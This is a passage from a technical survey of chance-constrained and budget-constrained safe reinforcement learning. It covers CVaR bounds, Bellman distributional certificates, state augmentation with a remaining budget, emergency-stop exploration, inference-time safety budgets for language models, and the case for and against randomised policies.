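Setting t = 0 gives Markov's bound, E[N] / (d + 1). A higher t can give a much tighter bound because it ignores visits that the budget allows. Suppose d = 4, and a policy makes four visits on 50% of runs, ten on 1% and none on the rest. The average is 2.1 visits, so Markov's bound is 2.1/5 = 42%. At t = 4, only the runs with ten visits count, and each exceeds t by six. The bound is then 0.01 × 6 / (5 − 4) = 6%, the lowest that any t gives, while the true probability of exceeding the budget is 1%.

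For the joint chance constraint, where d = 0, CVaR offers no improvement as long as E[N] is below 1. There are two cases to check:

- If t is between 0 and 1, the bound is (E[N] − t · P(N ≥ 1)) / (1 − t). This is at least E[N], because P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].
- If t is negative, say t = −u, the bound is (E[N] + u) / (1 + u). This is at least E[N], because E[N] is below 1.

The best choice is therefore t = 0, which gives the familiar bound E[N].

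CVaR also requires memory, because the cost max(N − t, 0) isn't a sum over single steps and the best action can depend on how many visits the run already contains. But a learner that tracks this number can limit P(N > d) exactly, as the visit counter does. CVaR is then useful mainly when the designer also cares how far a run exceeds the budget, because it penalizes ten visits more than five.

### Bellman distributional certificates

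Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, address a problem that all the sampling methods share: after searching through many policies, a learner may select one that only looked safe by luck. They study tasks that never end and limit the probability that the discounted total cost exceeds a budget d:

P(Σ γᵗc_t > d) ≤ δ, with each cost c_t between 0 and 1.

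Their certificate is an upper bound on this probability for a given policy.

A discounted total can take too many values to track exactly, so the method rounds it. It ignores costs after a horizon H, whose discounted sum can't exceed α, and subtracts α from the budget d to cover them. It then divides the remaining budget into units of size η, rounding the budget down and each cost up. In Lu and Yi's power-grid test, γ = 0.85, d = 0.30, α = 0.005 and η = 0.0015, which gives 48 steps and a budget of 196 units. A cost of 0.1 at step 10 has a discounted value of 0.0197 and uses 14 units. If the rounded budget lasts until step 48, the true total can't exceed d.

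The policy chooses its action from the state s, the remaining budget b and the step number h. The remaining budget does the job of the visit counter, and the policy needs the step number because the same cost uses fewer units later on. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget runs out by step H. For a known model,

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − charge, h + 1), summing over next states s′,

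where a is the policy's action and q is 1 once the budget is negative.

The learner doesn't know P, but it can draw n sample transitions from a simulator for every pair of state and action. For each pair, it considers every distribution that is close enough to the observed frequencies and uses the one that gives the highest q. These distributions can give some probability to a next state that never appeared in the sample, up to 2.1% in the grid test with n = 1,500.

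### What the certificates guarantee

With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, these sets contain all the true transition distributions. The certificates of all policies then hold simultaneously, including that of the policy the learner selects after seeing the data. The learner doesn't need to collect new samples for each policy or correct for the number of policies. This avoids the gap in Shen and colleagues' proof, which covers only a policy fixed in advance.

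A further theorem concerns reward. With enough samples, the selected policy earns within ε of the best candidate whose rounded risk is at least ρ below the limit. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples it needs is

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The first term is the usual cost of learning a good policy, and the second is the cost of checking safety close to the limit.

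These results cover only deterministic policies and environments where each action can lead to a small, known number of next states. The theorem also assumes a solver that finds the best certified policy, but Lu and Yi show that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard. In their tests, they avoid this problem by checking every policy in a short list.

The proof would also require an impractical number of samples, roughly ten billion per state–action pair with the grid test's settings and ρ = 0.0035. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on meeting this requirement. With too little data, the certificates are too high for the algorithm to return a policy.

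### Tests of the certificates

The power-grid test controls a battery in a standard 14-node network, with 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies. The discounted overload may exceed 0.30 with probability at most 15%. Lu and Yi compare their method with a limit of δd = 0.045 on expected cost. By Markov's inequality, any policy that meets this limit also satisfies the probability constraint.

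With up to 1,000 samples per state–action pair, the certificate method returned no policy in any of 60 trials. With 1,500 samples it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best candidate every time. All 599 policies it returned were safe. The expected-cost method, with the same kind of confidence sets, returned no policy at 10,000 samples or fewer.

However, the best candidate's return is only 0.2% higher than that of the best random mixture under the expected-cost limit (4.464 compared with 4.455).

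The gain is larger in a synthetic test in which an agent passes through eight states and chooses a safe or a risky action in each. Risky actions earn more but are more likely to lead to a bad state. With eight million samples per state–action pair, the certificate method earned 4.400, compared with 3.908 under the expected-cost limit and 4.404 for the best policy on the list.

However, most of this gain depends on how Lu and Yi set up the expected-cost limit. A run can enter the bad state only once, and it breaks the constraint if this happens by step 13. The expected number of visits during those steps, without discounting, therefore equals the violation probability. Their test limited discounted costs instead, and a visit at the start added a cost of 1 although 0.5 was enough to reach the threshold.

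Lu and Yi also propose a model-free version that trains a randomised policy using the gradient of the violation probability. After training, it tests one policy on fresh runs and accepts it only if the estimated risk plus a margin is within δ. In the synthetic test, training took 168 million runs. The final check used another 602,267 and gave an estimated risk of 12.6%, or 12.8% with the margin, below the limit of 13%. The accepted policy earned 4.295, less than the best deterministic policy on the list, because the theory guarantees only a policy that nearly satisfies the conditions for a local optimum.

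### Comparing the methods

Here bias means an error that remains with unlimited data, and noise means an error that more data would reduce.

| Method | Bias | Noise | Model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit E[N] ≤ δ | too strict when visits cluster | moderate | none | joint constraint holds if the true average is within the limit |
| Probability gradient | none | high | none | safety on average over training, with idealised updates |
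| Probability gradient with critic | errors in the critic | lower | none | same, but only with an exact critic |
| Short windows | stricter than the joint constraint | between visits and whole runs | none | joint constraint holds if the policy meets the window threshold |
| Simulated joint probability | model errors, approximate gradient | low | differentiable | none |
| Safety margins | model errors | depends on the number of simulated runs | simulator | none beyond the simulated violation rate |
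| CVaR | overstates the risk, never worse than Markov | high, because few runs matter | none | budgeted constraint holds if the true CVaR is below d + 1 |
| Bellman certificates | overstates the risk through rounding | covered by the confidence sets | samples from every state–action pair | every certified policy is safe, with chosen confidence |

The final check in Lu and Yi's model-free version would work with any of the other training methods. If a policy fails and the learner submits another, each test has to be stricter to keep the same overall confidence.

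## How can a budget of unsafe visits be enforced with probability one?

An agent stays within a budget of d unsafe visits with probability one if it tracks how many visits it has left and avoids every action that might take it over the budget. If the model is finite and known, an algorithm can compute exactly which actions to avoid. Learning algorithms instead use a large penalty or a statistical estimate of the danger, so they only approach probability one.

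### The remaining budget

Let c_t be the cost of step t, which is 1 for an unsafe visit and 0 otherwise, and let z_t be the budget that remains just before that step. It starts at z₀ = d, and

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

A run stays within the budget d exactly when c_t ≤ z_t at every step, meaning that no step costs more than what remains of the budget. If the whole run costs at most d, the running total never exceeds d, because costs are never negative, and so no step costs more than remains. Conversely, if no step costs more than remains, z is still at least zero at the end, so the run costs at most d.

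Since this is true of every run, P(N ≤ d) = 1 is equivalent to P(c_t ≤ z_t) = 1 at each step. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues proves this equivalence in its first lemma. The equivalence would fail if safe steps could add to the remaining budget, because a run could then exceed the budget partway through and still finish within it.

If the budget applies to discounted costs, the update becomes z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ. Dividing by γ makes the remaining budget grow, because later visits count for less. With d = 3 and γ = 0.99, it reaches 8.2 after 100 dry steps. After 349 dry steps it reaches 100, which is enough for the robot to stay in the pond forever. A designer who wants to limit the actual number of visits should therefore leave the costs undiscounted.

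### Same place, different action

Castellano and colleagues show with a two-action example why the policy needs to know the remaining budget. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode. With a budget of d units, the best policy goes left d times and then right. A policy that sees only the state must go left with the same probability p every time, so it exceeds the budget with probability p^(d+1). For d = 3 and p = 10%, that is one run in 10,000. Because the budget must hold with probability one, p has to be 0.

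In longer tasks, the agent also has to keep some budget in reserve for dangers it can't avoid. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget k*(s, a) as the number of visits that action a in state s could lead to in the worst case, if the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards:

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where damage is 1 if the transition can cause a visit and 0 otherwise. A policy complies with the budget exactly when it never takes an action whose k* is greater than the remaining budget.

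Suppose a robot has to pass four puddles. At each one it can wade, which costs one visit and saves time, or take a dry detour. Between the second and third puddles it must cross a bridge, which takes two steps, and at each of them a gust may put it in the water for that step. Here is a run with d = 3:

| Step | Place | Budget before | Budget needed to wade or cross | What happens | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
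| 1 | puddle | 3 | 3 | wades | 1 |
| 2 | puddle | 2 | 3 | takes the detour | 0 |
| 3 | bridge | 2 | 2 | crosses, gust | 1 |
| 4 | bridge | 1 | 1 | crosses, no gust | 0 |
| 5 | puddle | 1 | 1 | wades | 1 |
| 6 | puddle | 0 | 1 | takes the detour | 0 |

Wading at steps 1 and 2 requires a budget of three, one for the puddle and two for the bridge. Without the gust at step 3, the robot would have reached the last puddle with one visit left and waded. This policy wades up to three times per run, while a policy without access to the remaining budget could wade only once because it would always have to allow for two gusts.

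Castellano and colleagues compute k* by starting from zero for every state and action and applying the recursion until nothing changes. The agent can then delete the forbidden actions and maximise reward by ordinary dynamic programming on the pairs (s, z). This approach needs no Lagrange multiplier, unlike the visit-counter approach to a budgeted chance constraint with δ above zero.

The recursion depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. An estimated model therefore works as long as it includes every possible transition. But if a gust has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each crossing, a learner that tries the bridge 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing one, and will then compute a minimal budget that is too low.

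### When no policy complies

A policy that satisfies the constraint exists if and only if the budget is at least the lowest k* among the actions at the start. Noise can make the constraint impossible to satisfy, as in the earlier gust example. If every action might lead to an unsafe visit, an episode of T steps needs a budget of T, and a task that never ends needs an infinite budget.

Normally distributed noise has this effect no matter how small it is. In the corridor example, the robot hits a wall with a probability of about 6 in 10 million per step. Over ten steps, it would exceed a budget of three visits on fewer than one run in 10²², yet no policy satisfies the constraint. A designer can make the problem solvable by assuming the noise never exceeds some maximum, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

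States with no safe action cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the robot slides from a dry slope into the pond whatever it does, and stays there for eight steps. Every action on the slope then needs a budget of eight, and so does any earlier action that might lead to the slope. With a budget of three, the robot must avoid those earlier actions even if the chance of reaching the slope is one in a million.

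### Finding the unsafe actions by trial

A learner without a model has to try actions to discover which ones cause damage. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with a row of machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The learner picks machines at random and discards each one the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a safe machine.

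If three of ten machines each cause damage in 1% of uses, the learner finds all three within 1,270 rounds on average, according to the paper's bound. It uses each unsafe machine 100 times on average before discarding it, and suffers damage exactly three times in total. But it can't tell when it has found them all unless it knows the lowest risk an unsafe machine might have. After 1,000 uses without damage, a machine could still have a risk of 0.3%.

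In a decision problem with many steps, damage may come long after the action that made it unavoidable. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) therefore learn a barrier function in *Assured RL*, which is 0 for an action if some safe continuation exists and −∞ if none does. The learner updates this function much as Q-learning updates its estimates of reward, but independently of the rewards. The 2021 paper proves that such a learner identifies the unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps, and extends the approach to positive budgets. It acknowledges that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model.

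### Sauté RL replaces the ban with a penalty

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought the remaining budget into deep reinforcement learning. They trace the idea to a 2005 control-theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski. Their method adds z to the state and changes the cost that the agent minimises:

c̃(s, z, a) = c(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and ∞ if z < 0.

If the optimal policy has a finite expected cost, it has zero probability of exceeding the budget. It also has the lowest ordinary cost among the policies that comply, so it solves the original problem. If no policy complies, every policy has an infinite cost and the theorem doesn't apply.

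Learning algorithms can't work with infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n per step. They prove that as n grows, the lowest achievable cost rises towards its value under the infinite penalty. But this doesn't guarantee that the best policy for any particular n complies with the budget with probability one.

A short calculation shows what a finite n does guarantee. Suppose ordinary costs lie between 0 and 1 and some policy always stays within the budget. That policy's discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ). A run that first exceeds the budget at step τ costs at least γ^τ · n/(1 − γ), and the optimal policy can't cost more on average than the safe one. Therefore

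E[γ^τ] ≤ 1/n, where runs that never exceed the budget count as 0.

Sootla and colleagues use n = 200 for a double pendulum. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows the optimal policy to exceed its budget at the start on up to 0.5% of runs, or by step 200 on up to 3.7%. A finite penalty therefore gives a chance constraint that weakens over time, and this constraint is guaranteed only if the learner finds the optimal policy.

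Raising n tightens this bound but makes learning harder. In the double-pendulum test, the average return was 79.3 at n = 100 and 84.0 at n = 1,000, then fell to 76.4 at n = 100,000. Runs with unusually high safety costs also became more common at the largest values of n, and Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

Another drawback of the penalty is that the agent has no incentive to leave the pond once the budget is gone, because every action then incurs a penalty of n. If noise makes the constraint infeasible, the algorithm still returns a policy, but that policy has not been trained to limit the damage after a violation.

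### What Sauté RL achieved

The method works as a wrapper around the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can use it. A single policy can also learn to handle many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained one with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only for 60. When they left the remaining budget out of the double-pendulum policy's input, the policy left part of the budget unused and performed worse.

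In a simpler pendulum task, they report policies that are safe "with probability 1". Their evidence is that five trained policies, tested 100 times each, never exceeded the budget. Those 500 runs show only that the policies' average risk of exceeding it is below about 0.6%.

Safety Gym was harder. The next table gives results calculated from training runs for a point robot with a cost budget of 20. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, and a "CVaR limit" is a constraint on the average cost of the worst runs.

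| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 16.18 | 52 | 55 | 2.89 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.21 | 52 | 55 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 17.92 | 52 | 58 | 2.93 |
| CVaR limit | 0.93 | 0 | 33 | 2.90 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 |

Even the unconstrained policy has an average cost below 20, so it already satisfies an expected-cost limit equal to the budget, although at least one run in ten has a cost of 52 or more. Sauté TRPO has a slightly lower return, but at most 1% of its runs incur any cost. Because the average over all runs is 0.19, the runs that do incur a cost must average at least 19. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a few evaluation runs exceeded the budget and that the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

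Later papers use augmented states in other settings, such as exploration in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) and average reward over unlimited time in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026).

### Error bars and an emergency stop

Wachi and colleagues (2023) require safety during training as well. In their generalised safe exploration problem, the cost g(s_t, a_t) must never exceed a threshold b_t, which the agent learns only when it reaches step t. If b_t is the remaining budget, this requirement is the probability-one constraint.

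The MASE algorithm isn't given g in advance. It estimates the cost of each action as μ(s, a) with an error bar Γ(s, a), and assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the true costs lie within their error bars. It permits an action only if μ + Γ ≤ b_t. If b_t is 0.4, it permits an action with an estimated cost of 0.1 ± 0.2 but rejects one with 0.2 ± 0.3, even though the second may well be safe.

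If the agent reaches a state with no permitted action, MASE triggers an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the agent to the start. To discourage a repeat, MASE replaces the reward of the previous step with −c/Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest error bar among the available actions. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 when that error bar is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. Early stops are often false alarms, so the penalties for them are smaller. MASE recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve.

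The error bars are right with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they are, the agent never violates the constraint during training. This guarantee differs from a risk of δ per run, because if the error bars are wrong, the agent may violate the constraint on many runs.

Much of the guarantee depends on the emergency stop. Suppose each unsafe visit costs 1 and the agent has an undiscounted budget. While at least one visit remains, MASE permits every action, because no action can cost more than 1. It intervenes only when the budget has run out, and by then the robot may already be sliding towards the pond. Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget accounts for such situations in advance, whereas MASE needs a stop that works instantly in any state. Wachi and colleagues admit that stops can be expensive or undesirable, for instance at hazardous sites. The Mars rover, their own motivating example,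 cannot return instantly to its starting point.

In tests on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 20, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training. Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes, and TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian did so repeatedly. After training, however, MASE earned less reward than the others. It could also end an episode before the cost rose too high, which the other algorithms could not do.

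The theorem for this version of MASE doesn't quite cover the experiment. It applies when the cost is modeled with a Gaussian process, which predicts unknown values from nearby observations, and the cost function has a bounded norm. With the smooth kernel used in the tests, a bounded norm rules out sudden jumps, but the cost in Safety Gym jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. The experiment also uses a deep Gaussian process, which is a different model.

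### An average can't become a per-step guarantee

Wachi and colleagues claim in the 2023 paper that a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states is also a special case of their probability-one problem. Their proof sets the cost at step t to the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state at that step. The threshold is the limit ξ minus the expected number of earlier visits, without discounting. Both are fixed numbers once the policy is fixed, so requiring the cost to stay within the threshold with probability one is the same as simply requiring it to stay within the threshold.

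Policy A is in the pond with probability 1% at each of ten steps. With a limit of 0.10, the cost at step 3 is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.08, so the constraint holds. It holds even if the robot was in the water at both earlier steps, because neither number depends on what happened in that run. If the agent instead subtracted actual visits from 0.10, the first visit would break the constraint. The rewritten problem would then forbid all visits, which is much stricter than the original limit.

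The problem requires a learning agent to know the threshold when it reaches step t, but the agent doesn't, because the threshold also changes with the policy. The paper says typical problems with limits on expected cumulative cost are outside its scope, but a limit on expected visits is one such problem. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues no longer makes the claim. It converts expected totals only into expected costs at each step, and probability-one budgets only into probability-one limits at each step.

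### Budgets for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the remaining budget to control what a language model writes. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate cost model scores the harmfulness of the text as it grows, and the total must not exceed 10. The system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

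InferenceGuard generates several possible continuations at a time and keeps the best ones. A small critic network uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished response will stay within budget and how useful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five sampled responses to each training prompt. They also describe a simpler version for when the cost model can score unfinished text directly.

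InferenceGuard's main safety theorem carries over the result from Sauté RL that an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one if its cost under the infinite penalty is finite. Further results show that it is enough to find this policy using the model's internal state instead of the text. But the theorem covers an optimal policy, and InferenceGuard may not find one because it searches a limited number of samples with an imperfect critic. The critic also accepts an unfinished continuation even if its safety score is only just above 0.5.

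Ji and colleagues measured the share of responses with a total cost of at most 10 on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety evaluation dataset. The share was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had it. Each was the highest share among the methods compared on that model. Versions of the other methods that used a Lagrange multiplier often had acceptable average costs but didn't keep every response within budget.

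The 9% of failures with Alpaca-7B must come from the search or the critic. The environment has no noise, because adding a token always has the same result, and nearly every prompt has some harmless answer, such as a short refusal. A decoder could check each finished response and replace any that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal. This would satisfy the constraint on every prompt as long as the refusal itself scored below 10, but some answers would be less useful.

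Even a 100% safety rate depends on the cost model, which determines both the budget and the measured safety. A harmful response that the cost model doesn't detect counts as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

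## Is a policy that meets the chance constraint safe enough?

A joint chance constraint allows up to a share δ of runs to enter the unsafe set, without restricting how or why they do. An optimiser uses this freedom to increase reward. The resulting policy may enter the unsafe set deliberately because avoiding it would reduce reward, choose at random whether to take a dangerous route, or leave the robot in the unsafe set for the rest of the run after it first enters. A limit on the expected number of visits discourages long stays, but not deliberate entry or random choices.

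### Failing because it is cheaper

A 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues warned that optimal policies under a joint chance constraint can be "controversial". When every safe action has a high cost, the best policy may favour actions that are likely to violate the constraint. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid and colleagues, June 2026) traces the problem to the objective, which averages cost over all runs, including the unsafe ones. A quadcopter that crashes early uses little battery power, so crashing lowers the average cost, even though the remaining charge doesn't matter after a crash.

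Their smallest example has a single decision. The first action has cost 0 and always leads to an unsafe state. The second has cost 1 and leads to a safe state half the time. The constraint requires safety with probability at least 25%. Always taking the second action would give 50% safety at a cost of 1, but the only optimal policy takes it half the time, which lowers safety to exactly 25% and the average cost to 0.5. Each safe run still has cost 1, so the whole reduction comes from runs that take the first action and are certain to be unsafe.

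The Lagrange multiplier λ measures this incentive. In the example λ is 2, because each additional percentage point of safety lowers the objective by 0.02. If the operator's loss from a failure is greater than 2, including that loss in the objective makes the second action the best choice every time. This is the simplest remedy, but someone has to put a number on that loss, and designers often choose a constraint because they can't.

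### Ignoring the cost of unsafe runs

Schmid and colleagues instead remove unsafe runs from the objective. Simply adding up the cost of all safe runs would create a new incentive to fail: a robot that has used a lot of energy fighting a headwind could lower the total by crashing, because its cost would no longer count. They avoid this by giving each run h a weight a(h) between 0 and 1, and solving

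minimise E[a(h) · cost(h)] subject to E[a(h) · S(h)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where S(h) is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The optimiser chooses the policy and the weights together. Unsafe runs get a weight of 0, since they would add cost without helping to meet the constraint, and so do the most expensive safe runs. The problem therefore amounts to minimising the average cost of the cheapest safe runs that make up a share 1 − δ of all runs. If the required safety is 60%, the 600 cheapest safe runs out of 1,000 count. Crashing on one of the other 400 saves nothing.

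The weight depends on the whole run, so the state needs more memory. They add an absorbing failure state, which does the job of the violation flag, and a running total c of the cost so far. After the last step, the controller makes one extra decision u, which is 1 if the run counts and 0 if it doesn't. The run then contributes u · c to the objective and u · S to the constraint. Both are ordinary expectations, so this is a constrained Markov decision process, and backward recursion with a search over λ can solve it. For a given λ, a safe run counts if it costs less than λ. (One of their formulas gives this threshold as λδ, but in the problem they actually solve it is λ.)

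The new objective removes the reward for deliberate failure without penalising it. In the one-decision example, always taking the second action is safe on 50% of runs and taking it half the time is safe on 25%, yet the two policies now score equally. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies. But as written, it maximises the probability that a run is both safe and counted, which is 25% for both policies. Maximising the probability of safety itself, while keeping the original constraint, would select the safer one. The researchers found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in their larger experiments.

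### Four maps

In those experiments, a vehicle has 15 steps to reach a target in a 10 × 10 square without entering an obstacle. It chooses a speed and a heading at each step, and noise disturbs its steering and position. The cost is the sum of the speeds, which is roughly the distance driven. Hitting an obstacle and failing to reach the target both count as violations, and the required probability of success is 60%. The table gives average costs over 1,000 simulated runs of each policy on each map.

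| Map | Safe runs: standard | Safe runs: new | Unsafe runs: standard | Unsafe runs: new | All runs: standard | All runs: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

The new objective lowers the average cost of safe runs by 1% to 24%, but raises the average cost of all runs by 1% to 27%. Under the standard objective, an unsafe run has a cost below 1, which means the vehicle hardly leaves its starting point. Under the new objective, the vehicle sets out every time, and unsafe runs happen when it tries to cut corners.

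The new policies don't fail less often. Judging by the averages in the table, both kinds of policy succeed on roughly 57% to 62% of runs. The difference is that under the new objective, the operator gets safe runs with a lower cost in return for more failures. On the map with a slit, which offers a short but risky way through the obstacle, lowering λ from 20 to 14 under this objective reduces the success rate from 96% to 46% and the cost of a safe run from 16.99 to 12.41. Under the standard objective, allowing more failures only makes more vehicles stay at the start and leaves the cost of a safe run unchanged.

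Whether this is an improvement depends on the kind of failure. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot does no harm, but one that clips an obstacle on a shortcut may be damaged or hurt someone. On these maps the new objective replaces many missed deliveries with collisions, because the constraint treats the two alike. A designer who considers collisions worse should constrain only those and treat a missed delivery as lost reward.

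These results come from dynamic programming on a grid. Tracking the running total of cost expands 2,500 positions into 562,500 states, and solving for each value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds. Schmid and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on the new objective, which took 91 to 132 minutes per map. The learned policies' safe runs had a lower cost than those of the standard grid policy only on the simplest map. On the map with a slit, the learned policy never went through it. The learner is rewarded for safety only at the end of a successful run, and its training starts from a very cautious policy, which Schmid and colleagues suggest may explain the long routes.

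### Choosing between two actions by coin toss

The policy in the one-decision example picks each action half the time, and the exact solutions described earlier may choose one of two policies at random before each run. Shen and colleagues argue that an optimal policy can even choose randomly between two actions in every state, with unequal probabilities.

Suppose the robot has three ways past the pond and δ is 10%. A detour has no risk and earns nothing, a path along the edge has a 10% risk and earns 1, and wading has a 40% risk and earns 10. The edge path is the best single choice within the limit. But wading on a quarter of runs and taking the detour on the rest also has a 10% risk and earns 2.5 on average.

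In general, by their Theorem 1, the best distribution over actions in a given state has the highest average reward among those with an average risk of at most δ. Here an action's reward is the expected future reward, and its risk is the probability of a violation within the next T steps, both assuming that the agent follows the optimal policy afterwards. By Theorem 2, the best distribution needs at most two actions.

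The reason is geometric, as it was for mixing whole policies. Each action can be plotted as a point by its risk and reward, and randomising between actions can achieve any point in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The best point with a risk of at most δ lies on the edge of this region, so it is either one of the original points or lies on a straight line between two of them. In the second case, the agent tosses a coin to choose between those two actions, and the point's position on the line determines the coin's bias. If δ is zero, a coin can't help, because an average risk of zero requires both actions to have zero risk. The agent can then always take the better one, which is Theorem 3.

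The proof of Theorem 1 has a gap because it checks the constraint only in the state where the policy changes. Suppose δ is 5%, the constraint covers the next two steps, and a gust at the gate blows the robot into the pond 5% of the time whatever the robot does. Otherwise the robot reaches the bank. The gust uses up the full 5%, so the robot may take no further risk on the bank. But the rule in Theorem 1 applies the limit to the bank alone and allows another 5%. The geometric argument is valid when each point represents a complete policy and a single limit applies to the whole run. Theorem 6 uses it this way and shows that randomising gives strictly more reward wherever the curve of best deterministic reward against risk bends upwards.

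Their numerical example has such a curve. A vehicle drives from (0, 0) to (15, 15) while disturbances alter its actions, and it earns more the sooner it gets close to the goal. A short route runs between dangerous regions and a longer one goes around them. With violations on 17% of runs, the mean reward was 0.8667 for the deterministic policy and 1.8259 for the randomised one. The deterministic policy always takes the longer route, because the short one would exceed the risk limit. The randomised policy sometimes takes the short route, and offsets the extra risk by staying further from danger when it takes the longer one. Its advantage lasts until the allowed risk reaches about 22%, when a deterministic policy can also take the short route.

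A limit on expected visits doesn't remove the incentive to randomise, since Theorem 4 extends the two-action result to such limits.

### Is it acceptable to gamble with safety?

In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) objects to randomised policies with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. People can predict what a deterministic policy will do, which makes it easier to trust and coordinate with.

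The usual reply is that the policy still meets the stated limit. Both vehicles in the example violate the constraint on 17% of runs. Which runs fail already depends on random disturbances, and a coin flip is just one more source of chance.

This reply is right about the average, but the controller has the result of the coin toss before it enters the gap, whereas nobody knows the wind in advance. The controller enters the gap even though the risk on that run is then above 17%. The owner of a fleet of unmanned robots may care only about how many are lost in total, but a passenger cares about the risk of this trip. A limit meant to protect passengers should therefore apply to each policy in the mixture separately, which removes any gain from mixing. Tossing the coin once before departure would prevent erratic lane changes, but the risk would still differ between runs.

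Requiring a deterministic policy doesn't necessarily remove the gamble. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), deterministic policies are suboptimal in finite constrained problems but sufficient when states and actions are continuous. In a continuous problem, a deterministic policy can use small disturbances in place of a coin flip, for instance by crossing the gap whenever the wind has pushed the vehicle to the left of its planned path, which leaves the risks as unequal as before. The disturbances in the example of Shen and colleagues could also serve this purpose, so part of the difference between 0.8667 and 1.8259 may arise because the training method didn't find such a policy.

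Requiring a deterministic policy also makes finite problems harder to solve. A linear program finds the best randomised policy under a limit on expected cost, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. McMahan gives an algorithm that comes close to the optimum in polynomial time, partly by adding to the state the reward the agent still has to earn. McMahan excludes chance constraints, citing Xu and Mannor's hardness result, but the algorithm should also cover the joint chance constraint if the state includes a violation flag.

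*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies training a policy with random actions and switching the randomness off before deployment. Switching it off can change the probability of a violation, so the developer should test the deterministic version.

### One wet wheel or ten steps under water

Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not losses that vary in size, because they do not account for how far a loss exceeds the threshold. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and asks the owner for a deposit to cover possible damage.

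Suppose each step in the water causes $100 of damage. Policy A, with its scattered single visits, and Policy B, with its rare ten-step stays, both average 0.10 steps in the water per run, so a deposit equal to the expected damage is $10 for either. A more cautious agency could ask for the average damage in the worst 1% of runs (the conditional value-at-risk at that level), which is about $144 for A and $1,000 for B. The joint chance constraint instead ranks B as safer, because B enters the water in fewer runs.

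The expected number of visits, E[N], does depend on how long the robot stays. If the robot under Policy B climbed out after one step instead of ten, P(N ≥ 1) would still be 1%, but E[N] would fall from 0.10 to 0.01. The short stay would therefore meet a limit of 0.05, while the long one would not. Counting every step makes E[N] a loose bound on P(N ≥ 1), but it also gives the robot a reason to get out, which the joint chance constraint doesn't.

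E[N] measures harm correctly only if damage is proportional to the time spent in unsafe states. If water reaches the motor after three steps, the third consecutive wet step should have a much higher cost than the first two, so the state must include a count of consecutive wet steps.

A 0-or-1 cost also ignores how far into the pond the robot goes. An alternative is to measure a safety margin Y, such as the distance to the water's edge, with negative values inside the pond. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that if the average of Y over the worst 5% of outcomes is at least zero, then Y is at least zero with probability 95% or more. This condition therefore implies the chance constraint, and it also takes into account how far in the robot goes. If the robot ends up 2 m inside the pond on 1% of runs, the other runs in the worst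 5% must average at least 0.5 m outside it.

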